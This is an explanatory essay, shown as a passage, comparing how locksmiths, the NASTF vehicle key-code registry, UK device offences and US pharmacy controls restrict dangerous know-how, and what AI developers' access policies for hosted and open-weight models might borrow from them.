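# How professions restrict dangerous know-how, and what AI access policy can borrow

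## How access to dangerous know-how is restricted

Some trades routinely deal in things that can do serious harm if misused. Locksmiths know how to open other people's doors, pharmacists stock drugs that sell readily on the black market, explosives dealers supply quarries and demolition firms, and exploit brokers trade in working code that breaks into computers. A total ban would stop legitimate work along with the harm, while unrestricted sale would also supply criminals. Each trade therefore relies on gates, which are rules or checks that determine who may obtain a dangerous item, piece of information or service. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use gates too, in the form of access programmes for vetted users.

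Access restrictions exist because so much know-how is dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmless or harmful ends. Which end a request serves depends on who makes it and why. A tenant who has lost her keys and a thief may both ask for the same door to be opened, in the same words. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes the same difficulty for AI. A question about how human antibodies recognise a virus may come from a student or from someone who means harm, and the wording doesn't show which. A system that judges by wording alone will refuse some people with good reasons and serve some with bad ones. A developer that cannot tell users apart faces what *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls an all-or-nothing choice between offering the capability to everyone and withholding it from everyone.

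### Four things behind a gate

How well an access restriction works depends a good deal on what it restricts. This may be a general technique (how locks open), specific data (the key code of one car), a material (a controlled drug) or a service (an expert doing the work).

| Behind the gate | Can a holder copy it? | Does use exhaust it? | Can anyone trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General technique | Yes, at almost no cost | No | Hardly, once it is out |
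| Specific data | Yes, but the copy fits one target | No, though the owner can change the lock | At the moment of release |
| Material | No, someone has to make more | Yes | At each change of hands |
| Service | No, the customer gets the result and not the skill | Yes, it takes up the expert's time | Through the expert's own records |

The most basic distinction is between technique and material. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), a review of that economist's work on growth, explains that ideas are what economists call "nonrival". Any number of people can use calculus at once, whereas a gallon of petrol or an hour of a doctor's time can serve only one user. Thomas Jefferson made the same point in an August 1813 letter to Isaac McPherson, writing that someone who lights a taper from another's flame takes nothing from it. He added that once an idea is divulged, everyone possesses it and the receiver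 cannot get rid of it. A gatekeeper therefore cannot ration a technique or take it back.

A gatekeeper also cannot easily release only the harmless part. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that "how-to" information has so many applications that a recipient knows either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, notes that a prepared person may need only the general idea, and that a clumsy attempt to suppress something draws attention to its value. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

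Specific data can be copied as easily as a technique, but a leak exposes fewer people when the data applies to only one target. According to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Consumer Tips for Hiring a Locksmith*, locksmiths can usually open cars, particularly those built after 2005, by entering a code from the vehicle identification number into a handheld device. A leaked code of that kind exposes one owner, and a gatekeeper can check a request for the code against the car's ownership record. These advantages apply only to data tied to a single target. Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for specific data whose spread creates risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Neither has a single owner who could authorise its release or a single potential victim who could make it useless by changing a lock, so restricting access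 to them is more like restricting access to a technique.

Materials are the easiest of the four to police because inspectors can count them and each item can be in only one place. American drug law relies on this. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, describes the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 as creating a closed system of distribution, in which businesses and professionals must account for each drug product and report certain transfers. A mismatch between what came in and what went out shows that something is missing. A stocktake can't detect the theft of a technique, because copying it leaves the original in place.

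When an expert sells a service, the customer gets the result, such as an opened door, but doesn't learn the skill. The expert also meets the customer, or at least reads the order, and can refuse. Shevlane gives the example of laboratories that make DNA to order, which have to screen requests in case someone wants the DNA for a weapon. Restricting a service works only to the extent that customers can't do the job themselves. DNA synthesis machines are spreading, and some people now want manufacturers to build restrictions into the machines.

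### The mechanisms

Three of the common mechanisms apply before anything is handed over. A credential is proof, issued by a trusted body, of who someone is or what they are qualified to do, such as the driving licence a car-hire clerk asks to see. A purpose check tests whether a particular request has a legitimate reason, separately from who is making it, as when a bank clerk asks what a large cash withdrawal is for. A quantity limit caps how much one person may obtain in a given period, like the daily withdrawal limit at a cash machine.

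The others apply after access is granted, though people who know about them may behave better beforehand. An access log links each release to a named person so that someone can notice misuse or trace it later; the sign-out sheet for an office van is one. Revocation means withdrawing a credential or access after misuse or expiry, as when an employer cancels a former employee's door pass. Liability means that a person or firm is legally responsible for harm that follows from a release, or for breaking the rules about it. For example, a bar owner who sells alcohol to a child risks a fine.

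Access logs are easy to confuse with purpose checks. The California Business and Professions Code (2023) requires a locksmith who opens a home for someone to record that person's name, address, telephone number, date of birth and identification number, and get a signature. The locksmith must keep the form for two years and show it to any police officer who asks during business hours. This log is probably a decent deterrent, since few burglars want to leave their details, but it does little to check the customer's purpose, because nothing on the form proves that the customer lives there.

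In the United States, the non-profit National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF) vets technicians and locksmiths on behalf of car manufacturers before they can access car security data. A technician who obtains a key code must file a form that connects the job to one vehicle, with the owner's driving licence and a document such as the registration or title. The customer's request is therefore backed by documents, which are harder to fake than a story. The form is kept in the technician's account. A technician who fails to file it loses access, and continued failure can end the membership permanently.

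The NASTF example also shows how much the mechanisms depend on each other. Without a log, gatekeepers can't tell whose access to revoke, and the log fills up with false names unless users need a credential. Liability requires both the log and the credential, as well as a person with something to lose. A gatekeeper who adopts only one of these mechanisms may find that it does very little.

### Diversion and displacement

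Diversion is one of two standard ways gates fail. It occurs when something lawfully obtained is passed to a person who isn't entitled to it. The term is common in drug control. The *Diversion Control Division* of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) attributes many of the problems of drug abuse to legitimately made drugs that are diverted to the illicit market. The DEA's *Program Description* identifies several groups responsible, including physicians who sell prescriptions, pharmacists who falsify records and sell the drugs, and employees who steal from stock. The agency also applies the term more broadly, to prescription forgers and armed robbers who never had lawful possession of the drugs.

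Many of the people on that list had passed the credential check. Stricter entry requirements would not obviously have stopped them, but an audit might have. Even an audit is weak when the thing being protected is information. The California Department of Consumer Affairs warns that unscrupulous locksmith technicians can sell details of their customers' home security to burglars. A technician who does this still has the information afterward, so an audit would find nothing missing.

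Displacement occurs when blocked users turn to another source that has no gate. Criminologists, who named the idea, use it more broadly. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, counts a change of time, place, target, method or type of offence. A common objection to gates is that people will just get the know-how somewhere else. If that were always true, a gate that did not cover every source would have little point.

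Ordinary crime mostly does not move elsewhere when it is blocked. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. The evaluators had looked for displacement 572 times and observed it in 26 per cent of cases. In 27 per cent, they observed the opposite, an improvement that spread to places, times or offences that the project had not targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall assessment, the crime that moved to another place tended to be less than the crime prevented. Cheque fraud in Sweden is a case closer to restricting know-how. New identification procedures greatly reduced it, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to a range of other crimes.

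It is much less certain that this applies to information. According to the same guide, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives, and how near those alternatives are. A casual shoplifter will not cross town to steal because the local supermarket has improved its security. Someone refused by one website can try another within a minute, so distance is almost no obstacle. Even for street crime, the measured rates may be too low, because researchers cannot count offenders who move to places or offences for which they have no data.

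Still, displacement can be an improvement. Criminologists call it benign when the crime that moves does less harm than the crime that was prevented. Similarly, restricting access helps if it deters the casual majority and sends a determined minority to a slower or less reliable source. How much it helps depends on the quality of that other source, which the gatekeeper seldom controls. Better records can reduce diversion from the gatekeeper's own supply, but they don't affect other suppliers who keep no records.

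### Books, hosted models and open-weight models

The AI models discussed here are programs that produce text, computer code or other output in response to a request. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A developer can host a model, which means keeping the weights on its own computers and letting people send requests over the internet. Or it can publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can copy, alter and run. In one of several intermediate arrangements, the developer lets customers adjust a model by further training without giving them the weights.

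Much of what a model can explain is in print somewhere, so critics of access controls have a point when they sometimes compare a model to a library. But a hosted model is more useful than a book, to honest and dishonest users alike. Someone using a book has to find the right page, understand it and work out how it applies to the case in hand. A hosted model answers on demand, at whatever level the user needs, and takes follow-up questions. Given the right tools, it can also carry out parts of the job itself.

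The other difference makes restriction easier, because the operator of a hosted model can see each request as it arrives, while a publisher doesn't know who is reading its books. According to Bengio and colleagues, the operator can inspect inputs for signs of attack, filter outputs, log information, flag abnormal activity and shut the system down. Shevlane, who introduced the term "structured access" for this way of deploying AI, likens it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users can use the tool but don't get the information they would need to build an altered version. In an early example, OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it prohibited and those it would judge case by case, and it could block customers who broke the rules.

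Most of the mechanisms described above therefore have some counterpart in a hosted service. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders of computer systems better access to AI than attackers get, sorts the technical tools into identity and authentication, controls on what the model will do, and monitoring. Credentials and access logs fit these categories easily, but the purpose check is harder to place. An operator can ask users what they want an answer for, but Wybitul points out that users can easily fabricate the context they type in. He would rely instead on identity checks, institutional affiliations and official certificates. These are better evidence of who a user is than of why they are asking. They also link real names to private questions, which he acknowledges is a surveillance risk.

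Of the four things that access restrictions can cover, a hosted model most resembles a service. But unlike a locksmith's customer, who doesn't learn the locksmith's skill, a model's user may receive a written explanation of a technique and can copy it to anyone. The operator can refuse later requests but can't take back an explanation it has already given.

An open-weight model answers on demand and adapts to the user as the hosted model does, but like the book it cannot be recalled. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the host of a model can do after release, including monitoring use, limiting its rate, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. They observe that a developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. They also acknowledge that open weights have real benefits, including private use on one's own computer,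 independent auditing and adaptation to neglected languages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests limiting downloads of the riskiest models to credentialed researchers. That would restore screening before access, but each researcher would then hold a file that can be copied perfectly, and diversion would be hard to detect.

Much about the older trades has no obvious equivalent in AI services, although the operator of a hosted model can keep a fuller record of requests than any locksmith's work order. Limiting the number of tablets a patient receives limits harm because the tablets run out, but capping the number of requests to a model may not, since one answer can be enough. A physician has spent years earning a licence and can lose it, while a person who signs up for an AI service with an email address has very little at stake. If a pharmacy's controls work mainly because a drug is a physical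 object, they are a poor guide to controlling a model's answers. If they work because a named professional vouches for each request, an AI developer might copy them, provided it can find people to vouch for its users' requests.

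## Locksmithing: the master-key secret and the vehicle key-code registry

Locksmiths restrict dangerous knowledge in two very different ways. They have mostly kept weaknesses in locks secret, sharing them with each other but not with customers. That secrecy failed publicly in January 2003. For the codes used to make car keys, locksmiths in the United States and Canada use a registry that vets its members, records their jobs and can expel them. The registry is still running, although car thieves increasingly use tools that let them do without it.

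### The master-key secret

Many offices, schools, apartment blocks and dormitories use master-keyed locks. Each occupant has a key to one door, and a caretaker has a master key that opens all of them. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, applied the methods of codebreaking to these locks and found that anyone with an ordinary key and access to the lock it opens can make a master key for the whole system. He reported the result in a research paper, *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (2003), and explained in a fact sheet for the public, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), that making the key takes little skill and leaves no evidence.

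Blaze finished the work in the autumn of 2002 and first circulated it quietly among lock specialists, police and security researchers. He then saw some evidence that the details were spreading in what he called the underground world, and concluded that a public warning would now do more good than harm. In January 2003 the *New York Times* ran the story on the front page of its business section.

Locksmiths were furious. Blaze recalled in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) that most who wrote to him called him both a moron, because everyone already knew about the method, and irresponsible, because it was much too dangerous to publish. A few added that it couldn't possibly work.

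The two main complaints are easier to reconcile than Blaze allowed. "Everyone" presumably meant everyone in the trade, and a technique can be familiar to locksmiths but new to a student with a dormitory key. But if so, a great many people already knew the secret. Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, told a security mailing list that the techniques were over 100 years old and that every locksmith who had taken the trade association's master-keying course knew them. He also remembered working out the master key of a hotel during the locksmiths' annual convention in Las Vegas.

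Some criminals knew the master-key secret too. *Locks and Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2003) cites a thief who in 1994 made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes and stole $1.5 million in jewels. One theft doesn't show how common the practice was. A home-made master key leaves no sign of forced entry, so many victims would never find out how the thief got in, and any count of such burglaries would probably be too low.

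Blaze's more serious charge was that the industry had not warned the people who bought its locks, though he had heard that it had known of the weakness for over half a century. Some designs resist the method completely, but they had sold poorly because buyers didn't know why they might want one. Schneier, a security technologist, agreed, and added that some customers might have given up master keying had they known the risk. Even if secrecy kept some thieves ignorant, it also removed any commercial reason to sell a better lock.

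This is a claim about what buyers would have done, and in early 2003 neither man could have had the sales figures to test it. Master keying is convenient, and many building managers might have read a warning and kept their locks. But the charge does not depend entirely on lock sales, because even a hospital that would never have replaced its locks could have moved its drug cupboard onto a separate key.

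### Should anyone publish a lock's weaknesses?

The best reply on the locksmiths' side is that locks are slow and expensive to replace. A software company can send a fix to all its customers at once, while a university has to pay someone to visit every door. That takes months or years, during which readers with bad intentions know as much as the university does. Donald Eastlake objected on a cryptography mailing list that a software mindset "just isn't applicable to this sort of physical world security". Faust (2003) answered that Blaze's paper was about locks in the first place, which is true but doesn't deal with the cost of changing them.

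Blaze's own fact sheet supports the locksmiths here. It offers no simple or completely effective remedy short of replacing a master-keyed system with one that has no master key. The people at risk, such as tenants and students in dormitories, often can't order the replacement. They depend on a landlord, who would pay for the new locks and may not be the one burgled.

Still, some precautions cost little. Blaze suggested keeping keys in a locked cabinet instead of using a master key, or splitting a building into several systems so that a forged key opens only one floor or department. Managers had to know about the problem before they could do either. The news reached at least some of them through FacilitiesNet's *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, an article for people who run buildings, which described the method as a former trade secret and passed on Blaze's advice to consider alternatives.

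The argument was already old. In 1851 an American locksmith, Alfred Charles Hobbs, came to London for the Great Exhibition and opened two of the most trusted locks in Britain, made by Chubb and Bramah. The Bramah lock had sat in the maker's window for decades with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs needed about 51 hours over 16 days. Some people thought it wrong to discuss the weaknesses of locks in public. An 1853 treatise on locks, edited by Charles Tomlinson and drawing on Hobbs's work, replied that rogues already knew far more about their trade than any book could teach them. It argued that honest owners needed to know if a lock was less secure than people believed, because the dishonest would be the first to use the knowledge.

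Hobbs had a stake in the matter, since he sold a rival lock. His case also differs from Blaze's in the skill required. Opening the Bramah lock took a leading expert more than two weeks, so a newspaper account of it was of little use to an ordinary burglar. The master-key method Blaze published takes almost no skill. Publishing it may not have taught professional burglars anything, but it put the method within reach of key holders who had never thought of themselves as burglars.

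Thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars rose sharply in the United States from 2021 onwards, after videos spread on social media showing how to steal certain models. These cars lacked an immobiliser, the electronic device that stops an engine from starting unless it recognises the key. Many of the thieves were teenagers. The manufacturers later offered a software update, but owners had to bring their cars in to get it, which illustrates the locksmiths' point about slow repairs.

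No account of the master-key affair gives burglary figures from before and after January 2003, so the harm from publication is unknown. The case for Blaze's decision to publish rests on three facts: criminals had already used the weakness, the trade had had decades to warn its customers, and he told the specialists first. The case would be much weaker for a technique that was new, easy and unknown to criminals. Security researchers have the same dispute over software flaws, where repairs are quicker to distribute. *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003) reports Schneier's explanation of why secrecy nonetheless appeals to people: when they are told that a man knows how to break into their house, their first reaction is to make him shut up. Blaze ended his essay with a similar story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who showed Army officials at Los Alamos how easily he could open their safes.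 The officials sent staff a memo telling them to keep Feynman away from them.

### How a locksmith gets a car key code

A car key code, by contrast, fits a single car. NASTF, the non-profit that vets technicians for car manufacturers, has run the registry for these codes since 2007. Automotive Fleet (2008) reported its extension to collision repairers the following February, after more than three years of preparation. The registry was meant partly to widen access. Car makers and independent repairers had founded NASTF in 2000 to close gaps in the service information available to independents, and the registry let manufacturers share security data with people outside their dealerships.

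Suppose a locksmith in Dallas wants to make keys for drivers who have lost theirs. She first has to join NASTF's vehicle key-code registry. According to NASTF's application instructions, she uploads a colour copy of her driving licence, proof that she owns or works full-time for a business, evidence that the business is in good standing, and her locksmith licence, which Texas requires. She also names two professional references who are not relatives. Her insurance agent sends NASTF a certificate directly, showing general liability cover of at least $1 million in total and $500,000 per event. The application fee is $100, and a two-year account costs $335. Approval usually takes two to three weeks.

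She also undergoes a criminal background check. Under NASTF's *VSP Registry & Secure Data Release Model Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025; VSP stands for "vehicle security professional"), a felony conviction or an arrest may exclude her. Colleagues who want codes need their own accounts, and sharing a password can lead to a permanent ban. To log in, she needs an app on a single registered phone with its location service switched on. Software that hides her location may lock her out.

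A customer then calls to say that she has lost the only key to her car. Under the rules, the locksmith must be with the customer and the car before using the security information, so she can't look up the code and cut a key in advance. The locksmith checks the customer's driving licence, and can accept other identification only if the owner's licence has been stolen and a police report proves it. She also checks that the name and address on the registration or title match the licence, and that the identification number on the document matches the one on the car. If a relative or carer has called on the owner's behalf, the locksmith has to contact the owner directly.

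Only then may she get the code from the manufacturer's website. The manufacturer may charge for this and set its own terms. She can use the code once, for this job. She may not store it, send it electronically, or give it to anyone except the owner or someone the owner designates. She also may not use it to make a key and post it, because that would bypass the requirement that everyone be in one place.

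Within five days she completes a customer authorisation form (the D1) in NASTF's system and uploads a photograph of the customer's identification. The software doesn't keep the photograph on her phone. If NASTF audits her, she has seven calendar days to respond. She must also report any misuse of the registry that she knows about, and she can lose her credential if she doesn't.

The registry relies on the locksmith to check the purpose of each request. She must check the customer before she gets the code, but she can submit the form up to five days later. When the manufacturer releases the code, it may know only that a registered professional has asked for it. NASTF can examine her paperwork afterwards, but a dishonest member could still obtain a code for a car without its owner's knowledge.

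She would be taking a considerable risk, because the car's owner would report the theft. Police and the National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), an American non-profit that fights insurance crime, can send theft inquiries to NASTF. If NASTF finds a reported theft linked to a member, it suspends the account immediately and without notice until the report is resolved. The log works because the theft and the key code can both be traced to the same car. Someone investigating a burglary committed with a forged master key had no way to look up who had learned the method.

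### Suspension and appeal

Immediate suspension is hard on innocent locksmiths. A locksmith may have made a legitimate key for a car that someone later stole in another way, and the terms do not define what counts as a link. A locksmith whose work is mostly car keys could lose much of her income while suspended. By contrast, when another member reports a violation, NASTF's registry manager inquires before suspending anyone.

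A suspended member can appeal to a committee chaired by a NASTF director, with six other members drawn from repairers, car makers, locksmiths and tool companies. The committee should meet within ten business days of receiving the file and report its decision within 14 days of the hearing, so an appeal can take a month even if it runs on schedule. The decision is final, and a member who appeals gives up any further legal remedy. Rejected applicants may appeal to the same committee, but they must give notice within ten business days, and if they lose they generally cannot reapply for a year.

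Having locksmiths on the committee gives members some protection from a regulator that doesn't understand the work. But it also means that locksmiths decide whether to expel or forgive members who may be their competitors or colleagues. NASTF reserves the right to decide what breaches its terms and to change those terms at any time, so members have far less security than professionals licensed by a state.

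### Size and cost

This is a small system. According to NASTF's *Accessing OE Service Information*, a presentation for California's car-repair regulator, the programme had 10,753 participants on 16 January 2026, though another slide refers to "over 9000" vehicle security professionals. Twenty-one car brands take part, and their procedures differ somewhat. In May 2026, CollisionWeek's *NASTF Highlights SDRM Vetting as Programming-Tool Vehicle Theft Threats Evolve* reported NASTF's figure of more than 471,000 secure transactions over the previous year.

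Dividing one number by the other gives about 44 transactions a year for each participant. The joining fees come to about $5 a transaction, excluding insurance, manufacturers' charges and time spent on paperwork. A working locksmith can pass that on to customers fairly easily. Someone who makes two car keys a year would pay over $100 for each, and might reasonably decide not to join.

NASTF has a lighter option, called assisted immobiliser reprogramming, for technicians who need such work only occasionally. The technician requests help from a remote service provider, who validates the information. The two then complete the job over a connection to the car, with a D1 form at the end. This appears to give the technician a service more than a code to keep, and it places a better-equipped specialist between the technician and the security data.

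### A patchwork of licences

NASTF asks for a locksmith licence only where the law requires one, and much of the United States has no such law. *Locksmiths* (Duffy, 2007), a report for Connecticut's legislature, found eight states that regulated the trade. Seven required criminal record checks but differed on almost everything else. The eighth, Nevada, left permits to county sheriffs and set no criteria for them.

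| State in 2007 | Test of skill | Check on the client | Record of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Yes | No | No |
| California | No | Identity | Yes, for two years |
| Illinois | Written and practical | Identity | Yes, for two years |
| Louisiana | Yes | No | No |
| Nevada | No state criteria | No state criteria | No state criteria |
| New Jersey | Exam or apprenticeship | No | No |
| North Carolina | Yes | Reasonable effort to confirm ownership or authority | No |
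| Tennessee | Written and practical | Identity, with several accepted methods | Yes, for an unspecified period |

People locked out of their homes have often left their papers inside, so Tennessee's rule sensibly let a locksmith accept a description of specific or unusual items that would be visible on entry. A burglar who had never been in the house would struggle to provide one. North Carolina also made locksmiths ask whether the client had a right to enter, but it did not make them document the call, so an investigator would have had little evidence to use later.

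Licensing requirements have changed since. Guidance from NASTF (2024) lists 13 states, New York City, and two Florida counties, Miami-Dade and Hillsborough, as having some form of locksmith licensing or registration. Tennessee is no longer on the list. For Nevada, NASTF asks for a card issued by the sheriff of Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. A locksmith needs the credentials of each place where she works, even if her shop is somewhere else.

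In states that do not license locksmiths, NASTF relies on its own background check, references and insurance rule. It counts anyone who obtains key codes as a locksmith, but a mechanic who uses only immobiliser codes, for example to replace or reprogram a part, needs no locksmith licence even in a state that licenses the trade. The mechanic must still pass NASTF's checks.

A business that registers employees under a main account must carry a bond of at least $100,000 against employee dishonesty, in addition to its liability insurance. The main account holder is also responsible for everything those employees do on the registry. These rules give the employer a financial reason to supervise them, which a licence alone would not.

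### Tools that bypass the registry

A thief who cannot get a code from a manufacturer may be able to program a new key with an electronic tool. Locksmiths and repair shops use these tools legitimately, and independent companies make many of them. CollisionWeek reported a warning from NASTF that sophisticated thieves increasingly use programming tools and unauthorised keys to defeat modern security systems, and that they also disable tracking features.

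In Autobody News' *Bridge OEM Collision Repair Info Gap, Prevent High-Tech Car Theft with NASTF*, Donny Seyfer, who runs NASTF, said that thieves break into repair shops and locksmiths' vans to take the tools, and have sometimes ambushed the locksmiths themselves. According to the article, making new key fobs is the most common way to steal a car. A vetted locksmith who follows every rule can therefore end up equipping thieves against her will, because anyone who takes the tool from her van can use it.

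This looks like displacement, although nobody has shown that the registry caused it. Thieves might have turned to programming tools anyway as cars became more electronic. Either way, vetting more locksmiths or auditing more forms would do little to stop thieves from using a stolen tool that works for anyone.

NASTF's plan, as Seyfer described it, would require users to have a registry ID to add a key or reset an immobiliser with an independently made tool. A database would record each transaction. Other functions, such as diagnosing an engine fault, would work as before. A stolen tool would be of little use to a car thief unless he had also stolen a working login.

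The plan depends on tool companies adopting the requirement, and Seyfer said they were not all doing so at the same time. He predicted that the rest would follow once thieves stopped using the tools that had it. That may be optimistic, because a company that stays out can sell to honest locksmiths who dislike the extra step, and it does not bear the losses from the thefts. Older tools may also remain in circulation. Seyfer conceded that the scheme was "kinda punishing the good actors" for the behaviour of the bad ones.

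### Has the registry reduced theft?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the registry's effect on car theft. Insurance Journal's *Vehicle Thefts Declined Nearly 25% Last Year* (2026) reported the NICB's national count of 659,880 stolen vehicles in 2025, down 23 per cent from 2024. Thefts had already fallen 17 per cent in 2024. The NICB credited coordinated efforts by police, car makers, insurers and itself.

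This evidence does not justify giving the registry much of the credit for the fall in thefts. The registry had been running for about 15 years when thefts passed one million in 2022, and they did so again in 2023. Crediting it with the fall since then would also mean blaming it for the rise. Used Car News' *Vehicle Thefts Fall in 2025* noted a continuing decline in thefts of Hyundais and Kias, the makes that had suffered most from the social media videos, and this decline is an obvious alternative explanation. The registry could neither have prevented nor ended those thefts, because a thief doesn't need an immobiliser code to start a car without an immobiliser.

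It would be more useful to compare how often someone had recently drawn a code through the registry for stolen cars and for similar cars that weren't stolen. NASTF and the NICB together should hold most of the records needed. A low figure for stolen cars would show that few codes leak, but not how many thefts the registry had prevented, because thieves with programming tools may never have needed the codes. For now, the registry's main demonstrable achievement is that it lets thousands of independent locksmiths and mechanics use sensitive data under named accounts, with a practical way to cut them off.

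### Britain's new offences for car-theft devices

The United Kingdom has instead used criminal law to restrict the tools. Car thieves there use devices such as signal jammers and amplifiers, which interfere with or extend the signals of keyless entry systems. Possessing one has not in itself been illegal, so prosecutors have had to use broader offences, such as conspiracy or going equipped to steal. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025), the minister said that the bill's new offences would reach people who keep just enough distance from a theft to escape existing law.

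The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 149 makes it an offence to possess an electronic device in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it to steal a vehicle, steal from one, or take one without authority. The section also makes it an offence to import, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply such a device. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

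A working locksmith who keeps a programming tool in her van should have little to fear. The offence depends on suspicious circumstances, and she has a defence if she neither intended nor suspected that the device would be used for theft. Under section 150, she needs only enough evidence to raise this defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Act contains no general ban on holding such a device, although *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, from NVCRP, a British partnership against vehicle crime, states that anyone who does so without a "legitimate purpose" commits an offence.

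The Act also does not create a licence for these devices or require sellers to identify their buyers. Its rules are stricter for SIM farms, which hold many phone SIM cards and can send messages in bulk. A business that supplies one has a defence only if it takes reasonable steps to confirm that the buyer has a good reason for having it and records the sale. Parliament could have required the same of people who sell car-entry devices, but under section 149 a court would instead have to look at the circumstances of each sale.

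The NVCRP and a trade report, Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026), both described the new offences as though they already applied, but they did not. Section 149 was not in force at Royal Assent, and in July 2026 the official text still marked section 150, which governs its defence, as prospective. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 what changes await further enactment* lists the vehicle-theft provisions among those awaiting commencement, along with guidance for police on seizing and keeping the devices. Until ministers bring section 149 into force, officers who find a signal amplifier in someone's car have to rely on the older offences.

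## Pharmacy: prescriptions and the pharmacist's duty to refuse

Pharmacy keeps very little of its knowledge secret. The law restricts drugs such as morphine, but anyone can look up the usual dose of a morphine tablet, its interactions and the signs of an overdose on a free US government website of drug labels. Patients need this information to take their medicines safely.

A pharmacist has to check another professional's decision as well as the customer, and must refuse the sale if that decision looks wrong. In principle, this is a much stronger safeguard than the one for car key codes, where the locksmith checks only her own customer. Even so, huge quantities of opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone, got past it in the United States.

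### The people a prescription passes

Suppose a surgeon prescribes oxycodone to a woman recovering from a hip operation. Before the tablets reached her pharmacy, the DEA had set a national production quota for the drug and registered both the manufacturer and the wholesaler that delivered them. The pharmacy must also be registered, and the surgeon needs a DEA registration and a state medical licence. The DEA (2019) put the number of registrants at 1.8 million.

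These are all credentials, and none shows that this woman needs this drug. The surgeon's examination is the first purpose check. In many states the surgeon must also look her up in the prescription drug monitoring programme, a state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. The database can reveal "doctor shopping", where a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors who don't know about each other. It is an access log that gatekeepers consult before the next release and investigators can search afterwards.

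New York set up the first prescription drug monitoring programme in 1918 and closed it three years later, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*. By 2021 every state had one. The programmes still differ in who may see the data and whether anyone has to check it.

The woman then takes her prescription to a pharmacist, who can search the same database and has a separate legal duty.

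### Corresponding responsibility

A 1971 federal rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription*, allows practitioners to prescribe controlled drugs only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for meeting these conditions, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". An order that does not meet them is not legally a prescription, and both the person who wrote it and a pharmacist who knowingly fills it are liable to penalties.

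A pharmacist can't avoid the duty to refuse by not asking questions, because the DEA interprets "knowingly" to include pharmacists who had reason to know that a prescription was invalid (Brushwood, *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of "red flags"*).

The usual reason to know is a "red flag", a warning sign that the drug may be headed for misuse. Common examples are very large quantities, early refill requests, dangerous combinations of drugs, and a prescriber whose patients all seem to get the same prescription. DEA decisions have also counted long trips to the pharmacy and cash payments. Most of these have innocent explanations. A rural patient may live far from any pharmacy, and an uninsured one may have to pay cash. The pharmacist therefore has to resolve the flag, perhaps by calling the doctor, before deciding whether to fill the prescription.

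The pharmacist also has to record how she resolved a red flag. The DEA investigated Gulf Med Pharmacy because it was among Florida's ten largest buyers of three opioids. According to FDA Law Blog's *Identifying and Resolving Red Flags* (2022), the agency's administrator found that the pharmacy had repeatedly filled prescriptions with obvious red flags and kept no record of resolving them. The DEA called the pharmacy's continued registration an "imminent danger". A pharmacy without that registration cannot legally handle controlled drugs.

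Pharmacies complain that nobody has told them exactly what the duty requires. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) objected that the DEA had never published a comprehensive list of red flags and had imposed the policy almost entirely through enforcement cases. According to U.S. Pharmacist, pain-management pharmacist Mark Garofoli said that before 2022 the flags appeared only in court documents that people needed a membership to read. Some guidance now exists, but the law firm McGuireWoods noted in July 2025 that it covered warning signs in a practitioner's behaviour and left out the steps a pharmacist must take to assess a prescription's medical purpose.

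The complaint is partly reasonable, because a pharmacist who can lose her livelihood over a judgement deserves to know how others will assess it. But a corrupt doctor could use a complete list to learn which patterns to avoid, and any fixed threshold would encourage prescriptions just below it. Vagueness is also a poor excuse in the worst cases, where the pharmacists themselves had recognised the problem and reported it.

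### Suspicious orders

Distributors never meet the patient and see only how much each pharmacy buys, so the law makes them watch for odd orders. The U.S. Code's *Suspicious orders* requires every registrant to run a system for identifying suspicious orders and to notify the DEA when it finds one. DEA training slides give two examples, an unusually large order and an order that departs substantially from the customer's normal pattern.

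Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA’s manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing* distinguishes a distributor's duty to report a suspicious order from its duty not to ship the order until it has investigated and dispelled the suspicion. A distributor must still report the order even if it reduces the quantity to make it less suspicious.

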